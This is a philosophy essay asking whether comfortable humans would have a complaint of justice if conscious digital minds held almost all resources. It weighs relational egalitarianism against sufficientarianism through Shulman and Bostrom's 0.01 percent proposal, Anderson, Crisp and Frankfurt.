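# Relational Equality and the Standing of Humans Beside Far Better-Off Digital Minds

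## Equal standing, having enough, and the question about digital minds

Relational equality is the ideal that people regard and treat one another as equals, without superiors and inferiors. Philosophers developed it with human hierarchies in mind, such as caste, aristocracy and the rule of one race over another. Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware, would be a much stranger case. Suppose such minds one day hold almost everything, while the humans living beside them are safe and comfortable and have everything they need. Would those humans still have a complaint of justice about their place?

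A sufficientarian, who thinks justice requires everyone to have enough, will be inclined to say that humans who have enough have no complaint about digital minds being far better off. A relational egalitarian may say they do, because people who are well fed and well housed can still live as somebody's inferiors. Much depends on what the humans would be complaining about, and the two views are closer than their names suggest.

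In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineered minds could get far more well-being than people do from each unit of resources. Such minds might think thousands of times faster than a human brain, cost much less to run, and enjoy pleasures without growing bored of them. Shulman and Bostrom call these minds super-beneficiaries. Because a little energy or hardware would benefit them so much, their claims would carry great weight under many moral theories. One compromise that Shulman and Bostrom consider leaves humans with 0.01 percent of all resources.

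None of this describes the present. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) treats digital minds as largely hypothetical for now, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026), in *Artificial Persons*, deny that today's AI agents have the capacities that make someone a person. The question therefore assumes that the digital minds are conscious and have moral status, meaning that they and their interests count morally in their own right. Without that assumption, the wealth would in effect belong to whichever humans controlled the machines, and the complaint would be a familiar one against other humans. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think a being could be a person without feeling anything. The question doesn't depend on whether they are right, because we are assuming that the digital minds have both consciousness and moral status.

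### Equality as a pattern and equality as a relation

Distributive egalitarians want people to have equal amounts of something, such as income, resources, welfare or the opportunity for welfare. By the 1990s one of the dominant versions was luck egalitarianism, the view that people should not be worse off than others through bad luck they did not bring on themselves. Elizabeth Anderson criticised the whole approach in *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999). She complained that its typical examples of people who should be helped were beach bums and people with gloomy temperaments or expensive hobbies, while the victims of slavery and caste were ignored. She also thought it was insulting, because a state that compensates people for their lack of talent has to base their claim on their inferiority.

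Anderson starts instead from what egalitarian movements opposed, a social order that ranked human beings by intrinsic worth. People at the top thought themselves entitled to use violence on those below, exclude them from social life, despise them, and make them obey and work for nothing in return. This ranking produced unequal shares of money and freedom and was used to justify them. On this reading, the negative aim of egalitarian justice is to end oppression, which people impose on one another, whereas luck egalitarians had aimed at the effects of luck, which nobody imposes. The positive aim is a community whose members stand in relations of equality.

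She calls the theory democratic equality. As equals, all people may take part in common discussion, others have a duty to listen respectfully and answer, and nobody needs to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing. More generally, two people are equals when each accepts an obligation to justify their actions by principles acceptable to the other, whereas on a distributive theory they are equals when their holdings match.

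People can have equal resources and still relate to one another as unequals. Bengtson and Munch (2024), in *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe*, point out that racism may be rife in a society where everyone has the same resources. Axelsen and Bidadanure (2018), in *Unequally egalitarian?*, borrow a subtler case from the philosopher Dennis McKerlie. In an imaginary city, the young thrive in a lovely residence, while the old live nearby, segregated, in a miserable retirement home. Everyone lives in both buildings over a lifetime, so everyone's life as a whole contains the same amount of good and bad. The city has no inequality under a theory that compares only whole lives. Axelsen and Bidadanure think it should still count as objectionable under any decent conception of equality, because of how one group lives beside the other.

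Relational egalitarians disagree about what the ideal includes. *Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* (2023) proposes five conditions for living as an equal: a person's social identity carries no stigma, others treat them with equal respect, their important interests weigh as much as other people's, others regard them as an equal, and nobody has dominating power over them. Bengtson and Munch doubt that being regarded as an equal is necessary. They imagine Connor, who believes that Black people are morally inferior but whose belief never affects how he acts or deliberates. They find that none of the available arguments explains why Connor's belief is unjust in itself. Their doubt is relevant to digital minds, which might privately rate humans very low and still treat them impeccably.

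Distributive equality has different implications for super-beneficiaries depending on what is equalised. Equal welfare would require giving each human more resources than each digital mind, since a human needs more to reach the same level. If resources were equalised instead, every mind would get the same share, and humans would be like the person with expensive tastes in the older debate, who must make do with an ordinary share. Anderson's theory does not depend on this choice, because it starts with how humans and digital minds would deal with one another and works back to the resources each would need to do so.

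Anderson's account of equal standing could include digital minds. She bases equal standing on the moral agency of all competent adults, who can take responsibility, cooperate with others on principles of justice, and form a conception of their own good. She was writing about humans, but none of these criteria is biological. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar use nearly the same criteria, a sense of justice and a conception of the good, which they take from John Rawls. They argue that an artificial system could in principle have both, and would then have the same basis for equal standing as a human. They doubt, though, that identical rights would suit persons who differ so much in how they persist and what they need.

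### Enough to stand as an equal

Democratic equality still needs a rule for distributing goods. Anderson bases hers on capabilities, the economist Amartya Sen's term for what a person is effectively free to do and to be. She wants everyone to have access to levels of functioning "sufficient to stand as an equal in society", rather than the same capabilities in every area.

For some things, such as votes, Anderson thinks having enough means having an equal amount. For most things, people can have enough without having equal amounts. A citizen of the United States needs to be able to read English, but Anderson sees no injustice in only a few people having doctorates in literature. People need decent food that they can share in company, but not gourmet meals. How much is enough also depends on circumstances. Climate and custom affect what clothes someone needs to appear in public without shame,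 and a person who cannot walk may need a wheelchair or an adapted van to get about as others do.

Anderson is a sufficientarian about most goods, including income, but an egalitarian about standing. Once all citizens have the freedoms they need to function as equals, she writes, larger incomes for some "do not seem so troubling in themselves". The income gap she would accept depends on how easily the rich can turn money into social rank or political influence.

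Classic sufficientarianism combines two claims. The positive claim is that getting people up to the threshold at which they have enough matters especially. The negative claim is that inequalities above the threshold do not matter. Some sufficientarians soften the negative claim, so Timmer (2021) defines the view as the positive claim together with either the negative claim or a "shift" claim, on which the reasons for distributing goods change once people have enough. The negative claim implies that humans above the threshold have no grounds to object to digital minds being far better off.

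Anderson comes close to the negative claim about income, but only on a condition that a future with digital minds would make harder to meet. An ordinary sufficientarian can set the threshold at a fixed amount of, say, calories or living space, without considering what others have. But the threshold for standing as an equal depends on what others have and expect, so if digital minds grow richer, humans might fall below Anderson's threshold without losing anything. A related view, relational sufficientarianism, rejects equality even in standing and requires only that everyone's standing be high enough.

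Materially comfortable people may also lack part of what Anderson means by enough. She wants people to be able to function as human beings, as participants in cooperative production, and as citizens. A generous allowance pays for food and shelter but does not give anyone a part in production, and she calls unemployment insurance a poor substitute for work because productive activity is so central to living as an equal. One could plausibly reply that she had in mind economies where some people work and others are left out, and that idleness may carry no disgrace where hardly any human works. This reply is less convincing for citizenship, because Anderson holds that private satisfactions cannot make up for public oppression.

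### Moral status, social standing and two kinds of respect

Moral status is how much a being and its interests count morally. Social standing is the rank that institutions, norms and other people give it. An enslaved person has the same full moral status as a duke but far lower social standing. For a long time people conflated the two. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Respect* (2003), "dignity" referred to high social position until the last century or so, though Immanuel Kant broke with that usage in the eighteenth century by attributing dignity to every person.

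One luck egalitarian proposal treats standing as a good that two people, John and Mary, can each hold in some quantity, like income, so that a distributive theory can share it out. Axelsen and Bidadanure object that standing exists only in how John and Mary deal with each other, and can't be found by examining either of them alone. If they are right, giving humans a larger share of resources might help bring about equal standing, but could not by itself amount to it.

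The usual argument for equal standing, which Bengtson and Munch report in Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's version, is that people are one another's moral equals and honour that fact by relating as equals. Humans and digital minds, however, could differ in moral status. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with higher moral status than a human a super-patient, and they note that philosophers disagree about whether one could exist. Some hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Others, such as Shelly Kagan, reply that the mental capacities that give humans their status also come in superhuman degrees. But a super-beneficiary could get a thousand times more well-being than a human from a unit of energy and still be a human's moral equal, in which case the argument for relating as equals still applies.

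Respect needs a similar division. Many people believe both that everyone has a claim to respect simply as a person and that some people deserve respect while others do not. Stephen Darwall introduced the division in 1977 to solve this puzzle, which Lingle sets out in *Rethinking Respect*. He argued that the word covers two attitudes. Recognition respect means giving proper weight, in deciding what to do, to the fact that someone is a person, and everyone has an equal claim to it. Appraisal respect is esteem for someone's character or merits, and it rightly varies from person to person.

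If digital minds outdo humans at nearly everything, humans can expect to lose much appraisal respect, and on Darwall's account that alone wrongs nobody. Humans would still be owed recognition respect, which no lack of talent cancels. But this division may be a little too neat. Lingle argues that real respect for people includes valuing their perspective and being open to its influence, and that merely behaving well towards them is a derivative form. Digital minds could observe every human right to the letter and have no interest in what any human thinks. On Lingle's account, they would then be missing a great deal of what respect involves, even though they would be missing little on Darwall's.

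### Four complaints about other people's wealth

Critics of inequality have long given several reasons for opposing it. Martin O'Neill's *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* starts from T. M. Scanlon's list: reducing inequality is often a way to relieve suffering, inequality creates stigmatising differences in status, and it leads to unacceptable forms of power. Comfortable humans could not make the complaint about suffering, but they might still make four others.

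1. The wealth of digital minds makes what humans have worth less. This concerns positional goods, whose value to their holder depends on how much of them others have. A sufficientarian can take the complaint on board without giving anything up, because a person whose money no longer buys what they need has fallen below the threshold. The cure is a bigger human share, or one that keeps pace with prices.
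2. It makes humans feel deprived. They have all they had before, and next to the digital minds it looks like little. Anderson gives this no weight when it is only envy. The feeling also depends on knowledge, so humans who never learned what the digital minds owned would have nothing to complain of on this score.
3. It damages their self-respect, their secure sense of their own worth and of the worth of what they do. Scanlon's essay *The Diversity of Objections to Inequality* describes the mechanism: where the way some people live sets the norm for a society, those who are much worse off feel inferior and ashamed of how they must live. He observes that this objection counts against the gap itself and not merely against the low level of those at the bottom. Low esteem may be less serious where nothing else goes with it, and Carter (2025), in *Relational Egalitarianism and Warranted Stigma*,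 doubts that stigma is so clearly unjust when the people who bear it suffer no wider social inequality.
4. It places humans under a superior. Digital minds that own nearly everything might be able to decide how humans live, whether or not they ever choose to, and exposure to unchecked power of that kind is what philosophers call domination. Higher incomes would not cure this, and neither would ignorance or robust self-confidence, since contented people can have a master too. A sufficientarian who wants to answer the complaint must either deny that a well-behaved superior does humans any wrong or count freedom from superiors as part of having enough.

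## The proposal to leave humans 0.01 percent of all resources

Whether 0.01 percent of all resources would leave humans poor, or poorer than digital minds, depends on how much there is to divide and how many digital minds share the rest. The complaints about rank and power also depend on why humans get a share, because people can receive a generous allowance for insulting reasons.

### Why digital minds might claim nearly everything

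Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get superhuman amounts of well-being from resources. Such minds could run faster, need fewer resources to live, and have preferences that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind with that preference would do very well with almost no resources, though on some theories satisfying such an odd preference doesn't add to well-being. Digital minds might also feel pleasures stronger than any human can. Evolution probably made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, because no single meal affects an animal's chances of reproducing as much as a few moments in a fire can, but engineers could design digital minds without this imbalance.

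The size of a mind may also affect how efficiently it turns resources into well-being. If well-being grows faster than resource use as minds get bigger, a few giant minds would make the best use of resources, and if it grows more slowly, a vast number of tiny ones would. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be something of a coincidence if the ideal size were that of a human mind.

A simple utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would have to give everything to the super-beneficiaries and let humans die out once they were no longer useful. Most people reject that, but ordinary principles also cause problems. If a government pays everyone an equal basic income, including digital minds, and those minds multiply quickly, the payment will fall until humans cannot live on it. If the government instead spends its money where it does the most good, it will fund an extra year of life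 for a digital mind before an extra day for a human.

### What the share would buy

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. Judged by total well-being, the split is about 99.99 percent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think it may also be at least 90 percent as good as humans having everything, judged by what ordinary humans want. Each side would give up little of what it cares about, so people who don't know which side is morally right, or which will prevail, have reason to agree to the split beforehand.

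The argument relies on enormous growth. In an economy a million times the size of today's, 0.01 percent is 100 times today's total. If 10 billion humans divided that evenly, each would have about 80 times what the average person has now. (The policy does not require them to divide it evenly. A few humans could own nearly all of the human share.)

The 90 percent figure has weaker support. David Mathers, in *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, complains that nobody has explained where it comes from. He guesses that it rests on diminishing returns, since people who are already very well off gain little from having more. But the returns would have to diminish very fast. Suppose that every tenfold increase in wealth adds the same amount to someone's well-being, which is a common assumption in economics. The split would make humans a hundred times richer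 than today, which is two tenfold increases. Keeping everything would make them a million times richer, which is six. The split would therefore give humans a third of the possible gain. For it to give them nine tenths, the economy would have to grow by a factor of 10^40.

Human well-being may level off sooner than that, and Shulman and Bostrom offer the figure tentatively. But as Mathers notes, Bostrom had earlier suggested that people in a very rich future might find new and expensive ways to live extremely well, so humans could be giving up a good deal. A sufficientarian does not need the 90 percent figure, because people with 80 times today's average income plausibly have enough, however much more they could have had.

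### Rich as a group, poor one by one

Under the split, digital minds as a group hold 9,999 times as much as humans. The average digital mind therefore holds as much as the average human when digital minds outnumber humans by about ten thousand to one. With 10 billion humans, that would be about 100 trillion digital minds.

| Digital minds | Digital minds per human | Holdings per head |
|---|---|---|
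| 10¹⁰ | 1 | Each digital mind has about 10,000 times a human's share |
| 10¹² | 100 | Each digital mind has about 100 times a human's share |
| 10¹⁴ | 10,000 | About equal |
| 10¹⁶ | 1,000,000 | Each human has about 100 times a digital mind's share |

In the last row, digital minds own almost everything, but the average digital mind is much poorer than the average human. "They hold almost everything" can therefore describe a huge population of individually modest means, though anyone who hears it will probably picture a class of magnates.

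Forecasts for the next few decades point to the upper rows. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* projects hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, counting systems with the outward traits of a mind whether or not they are conscious. Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts for *Futures with Digital Minds*, using a definition that requires consciousness. Assuming the first digital mind is a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median estimate was that digital minds would take ten years from then to have as much total capacity for well-being as a trillion humans. A trillion minds with roughly human capacities would put us in the second row. However, the sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important, and nobody has a good basis for predicting what comes later.

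Mathers thinks the original proposal blurs the difference between groups and individuals. A super-beneficiary is supposed to be an individual, yet the first route to such beings on Shulman and Bostrom's list is reproduction. Software copies quickly, so digital minds could soon outnumber us. Rapid copying is not evidence that any one of them is efficient, or even that they are efficient as a group, since a large population can produce a lot of well-being by using a lot of resources. Mathers allows that the passage on reproduction may be in the wrong part of the paper.

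This slip in the definition matters for questions of standing. If a thousand giant minds held the 99.99 percent, each would own about ten times as much as all of humanity, and humans would be living beside individuals far wealthier than themselves. If 10¹⁶ small minds held it, there would be no such individual to look up to or fear. The experts whom Caviola and Saad surveyed mostly expected something closer to the second case, at least early on. Asked how much of digital minds' well-being would come from individuals with over a thousand times a human's capacity, ten years after the first digital mind, they gave a median answer of 7.5 percent and most often answered zero.

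Digital minds can collectively have power over humans even if each of them is poorer than a human. Under majority rule, a human a hundred times richer than the average digital mind could lose every vote by a million to one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a rule of one vote per AI instance would give most power to whichever digital beings copied themselves fastest. So the complaint about living under a superior may remain even if individual digital minds are no richer than humans, because the superior could be a majority that no single member controls.

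Holdings per head are also a poor guide to how well anyone lives. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, so each digital mind would need 1/120 as much energy as a human. In the last row of the table, a digital mind with a hundredth of a human's holdings could then live on them slightly longer than the human could on theirs. It may also be unclear how many owners to count, because Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. A billion copies of one mind could count as a billion modest owners or as one very rich one.

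### Counting humanity as one group

Frank Hong's theory in *Group prioritarianism* (2024) makes comparisons between groups the ones that matter. Hong begins with a problem for the usual ways of ranking outcomes by well-being. Replacing one happy human with ten super-beneficiaries, each with a hundred times the human's well-being, raises both total and average well-being. It also improves the outcome according to prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more the worse off its recipient is. If each replacement is an improvement, then so is repeating it until no humans are left.

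Hong blocks this by giving priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. He first adds up the well-being within each group and then applies a function *g*, which rises ever more slowly as a group's total grows:

overall good = *g*(well-being of super-beneficiaries) + *g*(well-being of humans)

Let *g* be the square root, and let super-beneficiaries get *k* times as much well-being as humans from each unit of resources. If humans receive a fraction *x* of all resources, the sum to maximise is √(*k*(1 − *x*)) + √*x*, which peaks at *x* = 1/(*k* + 1). Humans should therefore get about 0.1 percent if *k* is 1,000, and about 0.01 percent, Shulman and Bostrom's figure, if *k* is 10,000.

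The match is striking but has little significance, because Hong chose the square root for simplicity. If *g* is a logarithm, the best division is half and half, however efficient the super-beneficiaries are. A function that flattens still faster would give humans more than half. The theory gives a reason to leave humans something, but how much depends on the choice of *g*, which the theory doesn't settle.

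The formula also ignores the number of individuals in a group, except as it affects the group's total. Hong describes a handful of extremely well-off royals, the Few, and an astronomically large population whose lives are barely worth living, the Masses. Because the Masses have more well-being in total, his theory can favour adding one more royal with a merely decent life over doubling the well-being of everyone in the Masses. In the last row of the table, humans could be the Few. Hong considers adding up well-being within groups differently, but also considers accepting the result, on the ground that humans are already the Few in relation to insects.

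A relational egalitarian will find that hard to accept, since it protects a privileged group at the expense of people who have much less. Hong makes a more promising suggestion in a footnote. A country may owe a linguistic minority its own schools and news channels even when the minority is as well off as everyone else. He thinks humans living among many digital minds might similarly have a claim to human schools and to planets where humans can live, even if everyone were equally well off and humans were no worse at anything.

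### Pity, or something humans can claim

Shulman and Bostrom's own comparison, which they make in defending the lasting protection of humans, is less flattering. They point out that people think it acceptable to protect "minorities with expensive support costs and needs", such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. The remark is made in passing and partly as a joke, and they use it only to argue that protecting a costly minority is permissible. But these minorities have little in common apart from the cost. Rhinos have no say in what conservationists do for them. Elderly and disabled people are citizens with the same basic claims as everyone else, and the royals formally outrank the taxpayers who support them. Humans could be comfortable in any of these positions, but their standing would be very different in each.

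Anderson tests such justifications by imagining that the people whom luck egalitarians want to compensate receive their cheques with a letter from a "State Equality Board" explaining why they qualify. The Board tells the disabled that their condition makes their lives less worth living than normal people's. It tells the untalented that others do not value "what little you have to offer in the system of production", and that the productive will let them share in what superior ability has made. She thinks no self-respecting citizen could read this without feeling insulted. Leaving the letters unsent would not help much, because the insult lies in the reason for the payment.

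Humans might get a letter like this: "Nobody needs your work any more, and you get very little happiness from anything we give you. We have set aside 0.01 percent of all resources so that you can live pleasantly." The remark about work is close to what Anderson's board tells the untalented. The remark about happiness is probably less hurtful, since few people take pride in how much happiness they get from what they are given.

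The digital minds could protest that they meant it kindly. Anderson answers this defence by distinguishing compassion from pity. Compassion responds to a person's suffering, whatever condition anyone else is in, while pity involves the thought that "she is worse off than me". When the comparison concerns qualities people take pride in, it becomes the thought that she is sadly inferior. Someone moved by compassion has no reason to keep giving once nobody suffers or lacks what they need, and humans would reach that point long before they had 80 times today's average income. Compassion can therefore justify a minimum standard of living for humans, but it can't explain why they should get a fixed percentage, which provides more as the economy grows. If the only explanation is that humans have fallen so far behind, the motive is pity.

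Another explanation is property. Humans own practically everything that anyone owns today, so they could regard part of the 0.01 percent as something they keep rather than something they are given, and keeping it would require no condescending justification. Shulman and Bostrom do speak of preserving human property rights. But existing property covers very little of what there will be to divide. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that the overwhelming majority of future resources lie in outer space, beyond the reach of existing property arrangements.

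A claim of right could reach further. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone should benefit from technological breakthroughs, including advanced AI, on grounds that include human rights, the contingencies of birth and what they call the global tree of knowledge. Humans could make a similar argument to digital minds, whose existence and wealth would have grown out of centuries of human science. But Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also appeal to beneficence, and if the human share rested on beneficence alone, the worry about the letters would apply again.

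Shulman and Bostrom rely mainly on compromise. Parties to a bargain do not have to pity each other, and someone who later honours it is keeping a promise. This seems to be the best answer to Anderson's test, provided the bargain is fair. But they themselves say that dividing resources by bargaining power comes close to "might makes right", and humans may have less bargaining power each year.

Need can also support unequal payments without insulting anyone. Mathers notes that disabled people in many countries receive benefits that others do not, and that few people think this is unfair. If humans cost more to keep alive, a government could pay them a higher basic income for the same reason. Anderson could agree, as long as the payment secured what humans need to live as equals and did not depend on judging their lives to be worth less.

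The later *Propositions* repeat the three policies and their percentages but leave out the comparison with rhinos and royals. In its place is a list of minimum levels for humans, each harder to defend than the one before:

- Everybody should have access to at least a fantastically good life.
- Everybody should have at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe. For 10 billion people this adds up to 0.001 percent, a tenth of the share in the original compromise.
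- Humanity as it now exists should control a significant fraction of resources and wealth, for example 10 percent, with a broad distribution.

A broad distribution would prevent a few humans from owning the whole human share. But 10 percent is a thousand times the original share, and it changes who is likely to be richer. Holdings per head would be equal if there were only 90 billion digital minds. If there were a trillion, each human would have about eleven times as much as each digital mind, and the digital minds, rather than the humans, might have a complaint.

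### Digital minds made to approve

Humans would be outnumbered, so they would also need others to protect their share. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live very well and want to preserve the arrangement, including when they design their successors. They think the arrangement would be easier to defend if the digital minds endorsed it, although the designers would have made sure of that endorsement.

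Shulman and Bostrom take this worry seriously. They compare the case with a plan to edit children's genes so that the children respect existing norms, which would trouble many people who see nothing wrong with teaching children the same norms. But they think digital minds may differ from children. Parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences. An edited child might also have buried inclinations that conflict with the implanted ones, while engineers could perhaps build a digital mind without inner conflict. The point about programmers seems weak, because having to choose a mind's preferences doesn't entitle programmers to choose whatever suits them best, just as having to pick a school doesn't entitle parents to pick one that trains children to serve them.

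Philosophers have mostly argued about a harsher case, in which people design AI systems as willing servants. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends making robots that want to serve human ends. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that designing AIs with moral status this way would violate their autonomy. Schwitzgebel and Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, worry especially about AIs designed to want to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (2025), by Eric Schwitzgebel, opens with Klara, the artificial friend in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who ends up in a junkyard, content with her years of service to a human girl. Schwitzgebel thinks that a person with proper self-respect will sometimes put their own interests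 first, so nobody should design persons who reliably never do, even if they would be content.

Respecting a human share of 0.01 percent would not make digital minds servants, just as most people grow up accepting that others own things without becoming servants. These objections apply with full force only if designers make digital minds accept much more than that. Shulman and Bostrom mention permits for reproduction and rules that make copies share one vote. They defend such limits by arguing that we would adopt them for humans who could copy themselves at will, which seems right. That argument would not justify a privilege that humans have merely for being human, and they ask whether defending one would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. If 10¹⁶ digital minds each had a hundredth of a human's wealth, lived under laws that favoured humans, and had been built to like it, the result would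 look a lot like the hierarchies that relational egalitarians oppose, with humans at the top.

The digital minds' approval would be weak evidence that nothing was wrong with the arrangement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a pressure on developers to shape an AI's preferences and stated beliefs to play down awkward questions about its moral status. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent is an unreliable safeguard when someone has engineered it, and that digital minds could become an "abused subordinate caste". They still hold that giving AIs specific motivations is not wrong in general. Approval would count for more if the digital minds could hear the case against the arrangement and change their minds. Humans would then keep their privileges only as long as the digital minds found the reasons for those privileges convincing.

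## The rich and the super-rich of Beverly Hills: do inequalities above "enough" matter?

Suppose the digital minds honour the human share, and every human can count on a long and comfortable life. Many sufficientarians would say that these humans have nothing left to complain about. Their best-known argument comes from *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (Crisp, 2003), which describes ten people who are Rich and ten thousand who are Super-rich. Somebody can give the Rich a fine wine, Lafite 1982, or give the Super-rich another, Latour 1982, but not both. The numbers show how well each person's life goes.

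| | No gift | The Rich get their wine | The Super-rich get theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the ten Rich | 80 | 82 | 80 |
| Each of the ten thousand Super-rich | 90 | 90 | 92 |

The Rich are worse off, yet Crisp sees no reason to give them priority. Even if the two groups were the same size, he thinks neither gift would be better than the other. "At this level, only utilities matter," he writes. The intuition is that nobody is owed compensation for being merely rich.

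Crisp criticizes prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. He supposes that raising someone from level 1 to level 2 counts for 100, from 2 to 3 for 99, and so on down to 3 for a step from 98 to 99. Relieving the pain of ten people, which lifts each from 1 to 51, then scores 37,750. Giving a very good chocolate to 15,000 people at level 98, which lifts each by one level, scores 45,000, so this view favors giving the chocolates. A prioritarian can avoid this by making numbers count for less among the better off. But a steep enough discount would let the ten Rich outweigh the ten thousand Super-rich, which Crisp finds almost as absurd. He concludes that priority for the worse off has to stop at some level.

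Crisp thinks priority ends at the point where an impartial spectator would no longer feel compassion. Any non-trivial benefit to people below that threshold takes absolute priority over benefits to people above it, and nobody above it has priority over anyone else. He wonders whether the spectator would set the threshold much higher on learning of trillions of beings far better off than any human. His intuition is that eighty years of high-quality life on this planet is enough for any being, and plausibly more than enough.

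### Frankfurt on money and respect

Harry Frankfurt had made a similar observation in *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987). He said that we are quite unmoved by the gap between the well-to-do and the rich. In his view, we are troubled that the poor have too little, and we mistake this for a worry about the gap. He also described a case in which ten people each need five units of some resource to survive, and there are only forty units. If everyone received an equal share of four, all ten would die, but an unequal division could save eight.

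Frankfurt thought that caring about equality was bad for people, too. Someone who measures their income against other people's stops asking what they need for the life they want. On his account, people have enough money when they are content, or could reasonably be content, to have no more than they do. A human who wants to build a boat needs to know what timber costs, but not how much money digital minds have, unless that wealth affects the price of timber.

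In 1987 Frankfurt wrote that once nobody has too little, the remaining gaps between people are of "no moral consequence". When he reprinted the essay in *On Inequality* (2015), he softened this to "no special or deliberate concern". Even in the first version, he allowed that inequality could matter through its effects.

Frankfurt's *Equality and Respect* (1997) deals with a complaint much closer to the relational one. *On Inequality*, which also contains this essay, describes someone who minds having less because it suggests that whoever is responsible "has failed to treat him with a certain kind of respect". Frankfurt answers that respect and equal treatment are different things. For him, respecting people means treating them according to the features of their character and circumstances that are relevant to the matter at hand. People who are alike in the relevant ways will be treated the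 same, but only as a by-product. Someone whose relevant features are ignored has a complaint regardless of what anyone else received.

By this standard, digital minds could give humans no processors and themselves no bread without disrespecting anybody. The account works less well for votes. In *Sufficiency as Freedom from Duress*, Axelsen and Nielsen (2015) imagine a society in which each aristocrat has two votes and each pleb has one. One vote makes someone a full citizen when everybody has one, but a lesser citizen when others have two, so a pleb cannot know whether one vote is respectful without knowing how many the aristocrats have.

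Frankfurt could reply that plebs and aristocrats share the features relevant to voting, so treating them differently is arbitrary. But digital minds might be much better at governing than humans. If so, he would have to decide whether the relevant feature is competence or simply being a person who has to live under the laws. A relational egalitarian will choose the latter, but Frankfurt's idea of respect doesn't rule out competence.

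### Humans as the merely rich

Crisp's verdict seems to hold if the Rich are humans with 80 times today's average income and the Super-rich are super-beneficiaries. These humans would be rich by any present standard. If a new source of energy turned up, it would be odd for them to demand most of it just because the digital minds were already better off.

But Beverly Hills is an unusual test case, because the Rich there are worse off than their neighbours yet better off than almost everyone else alive. Readers who feel no sympathy for them may be reacting to this high rank rather than to how good their lives are. Humans among digital minds would rank above only animals. The gap would also be larger. Crisp's Rich are ten points behind on a scale that stops at 101, which he takes to be the highest level a person can reach, and super-beneficiaries would be above that level.

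Crisp describes a group that looks more like the humans. They are very poor people in a society full of very wealthy and flourishing people, but all their needs are met, including the ones that aren't basic. He thinks compassion supports transferring at least some money to them, even if they would spend it on things nobody needs. So Crisp doesn't think having one's needs met is enough, and humans could be comfortable and still have a claim until they reached the higher standard of a high-quality life.

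The remark that only utilities matter has a further problem when applied to super-beneficiaries, who might get a thousand times as much from a unit of resources as a human does. It is harmless in Beverly Hills, where a gift of wine adds two points to anybody's life. Crisp mentions utilitarianism as one plausible rule for people above the threshold, though his principle does not require it. That rule would give the super-beneficiaries everything humans hold beyond enough. If enough were twice today's average income, humans would keep a fortieth of the 0.01 percent they get in Shulman and Bostrom's compromise. Frankfurt's doctrine doesn't call for this transfer, but humans who objected to the transfer would have to appeal to something other than sufficiency, such as the promise the digital minds had made.

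If the spectator did raise the threshold to suit the trillions of better-off beings, there would be another odd result. Every human would count as badly off, and humans would have absolute priority for as long as extra resources did them any real good. Crisp faces the same result with a contented dog. If the dog is at level 3, a thousand humans in considerable pain are at 6, and the threshold is 5, his principle would have us buy the dog better biscuits before relieving the humans' pain. He is prepared to take this seriously. He says he can feel something like pity for contented animals, and he repeats a story that the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart pitied his cat for being a cat. With a high enough threshold, humans would get priority, as the dog does, but for the reason that Anderson found insulting in her imaginary letters.

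Crisp's Beverly Hills example also leaves out power. The Rich and the Super-rich presumably live under the same laws and have the same voting rights, and owning a case of Latour does not give anyone control over a neighbour's life. The example can therefore show at most that comfortable humans have no complaint about digital minds' consumption.

### Casal's objections and the placing of the line

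In *Why sufficiency is not enough*, Casal (2007) first divided sufficientarianism into a positive and a negative claim. She objects only to the negative claim, that inequality stops mattering above the threshold. This claim looks plausible in the Beverly Hills case because everyone there is so well off, but it applies equally to a gap between the super-rich and people who have only just enough. If the threshold is 25, we can lower the Rich to 26, leave the Super-rich at 90, and ask again who should get the wine. Few people will now say that it makes no difference.

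Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, reports her conclusion that sufficiency principles can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them. Her objection has less force for humans with 80 times today's income. It would have much more force if the utilitarian rule had taken everything they had above the threshold.

Another objection applies however rich the humans are. Larry Temkin imagines two well-off people who apply for the same job and an employer who rejects one of them because of race or religion. The rejected applicant will have a perfectly fulfilling life, but the employer has still acted unjustly. A human whom digital minds rejected merely for being human could make the same complaint, and a larger allowance would not answer it. In *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, Monique Deveaux draws on research into health and social trust, and argues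 that sufficientarians handicap themselves by denying that inequality is relevant, when inequality may itself harm people.

Crisp also quotes Richard Arneson's doubt that anyone can pick out a unique level at which a person has "enough". Any exact threshold produces strange results for people close to it. Under Crisp's principle, if the threshold is 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this because he thinks compassion stops at the threshold. Casal and others have raised another objection, which applies to the cruder sufficientarian view that as many people as possible should have enough. On that view, a tiny benefit that lifts someone over the threshold would take priority over a huge benefit to someone far below it. Crisp avoids this problem by giving more weight, below the threshold, to those who are worse off.

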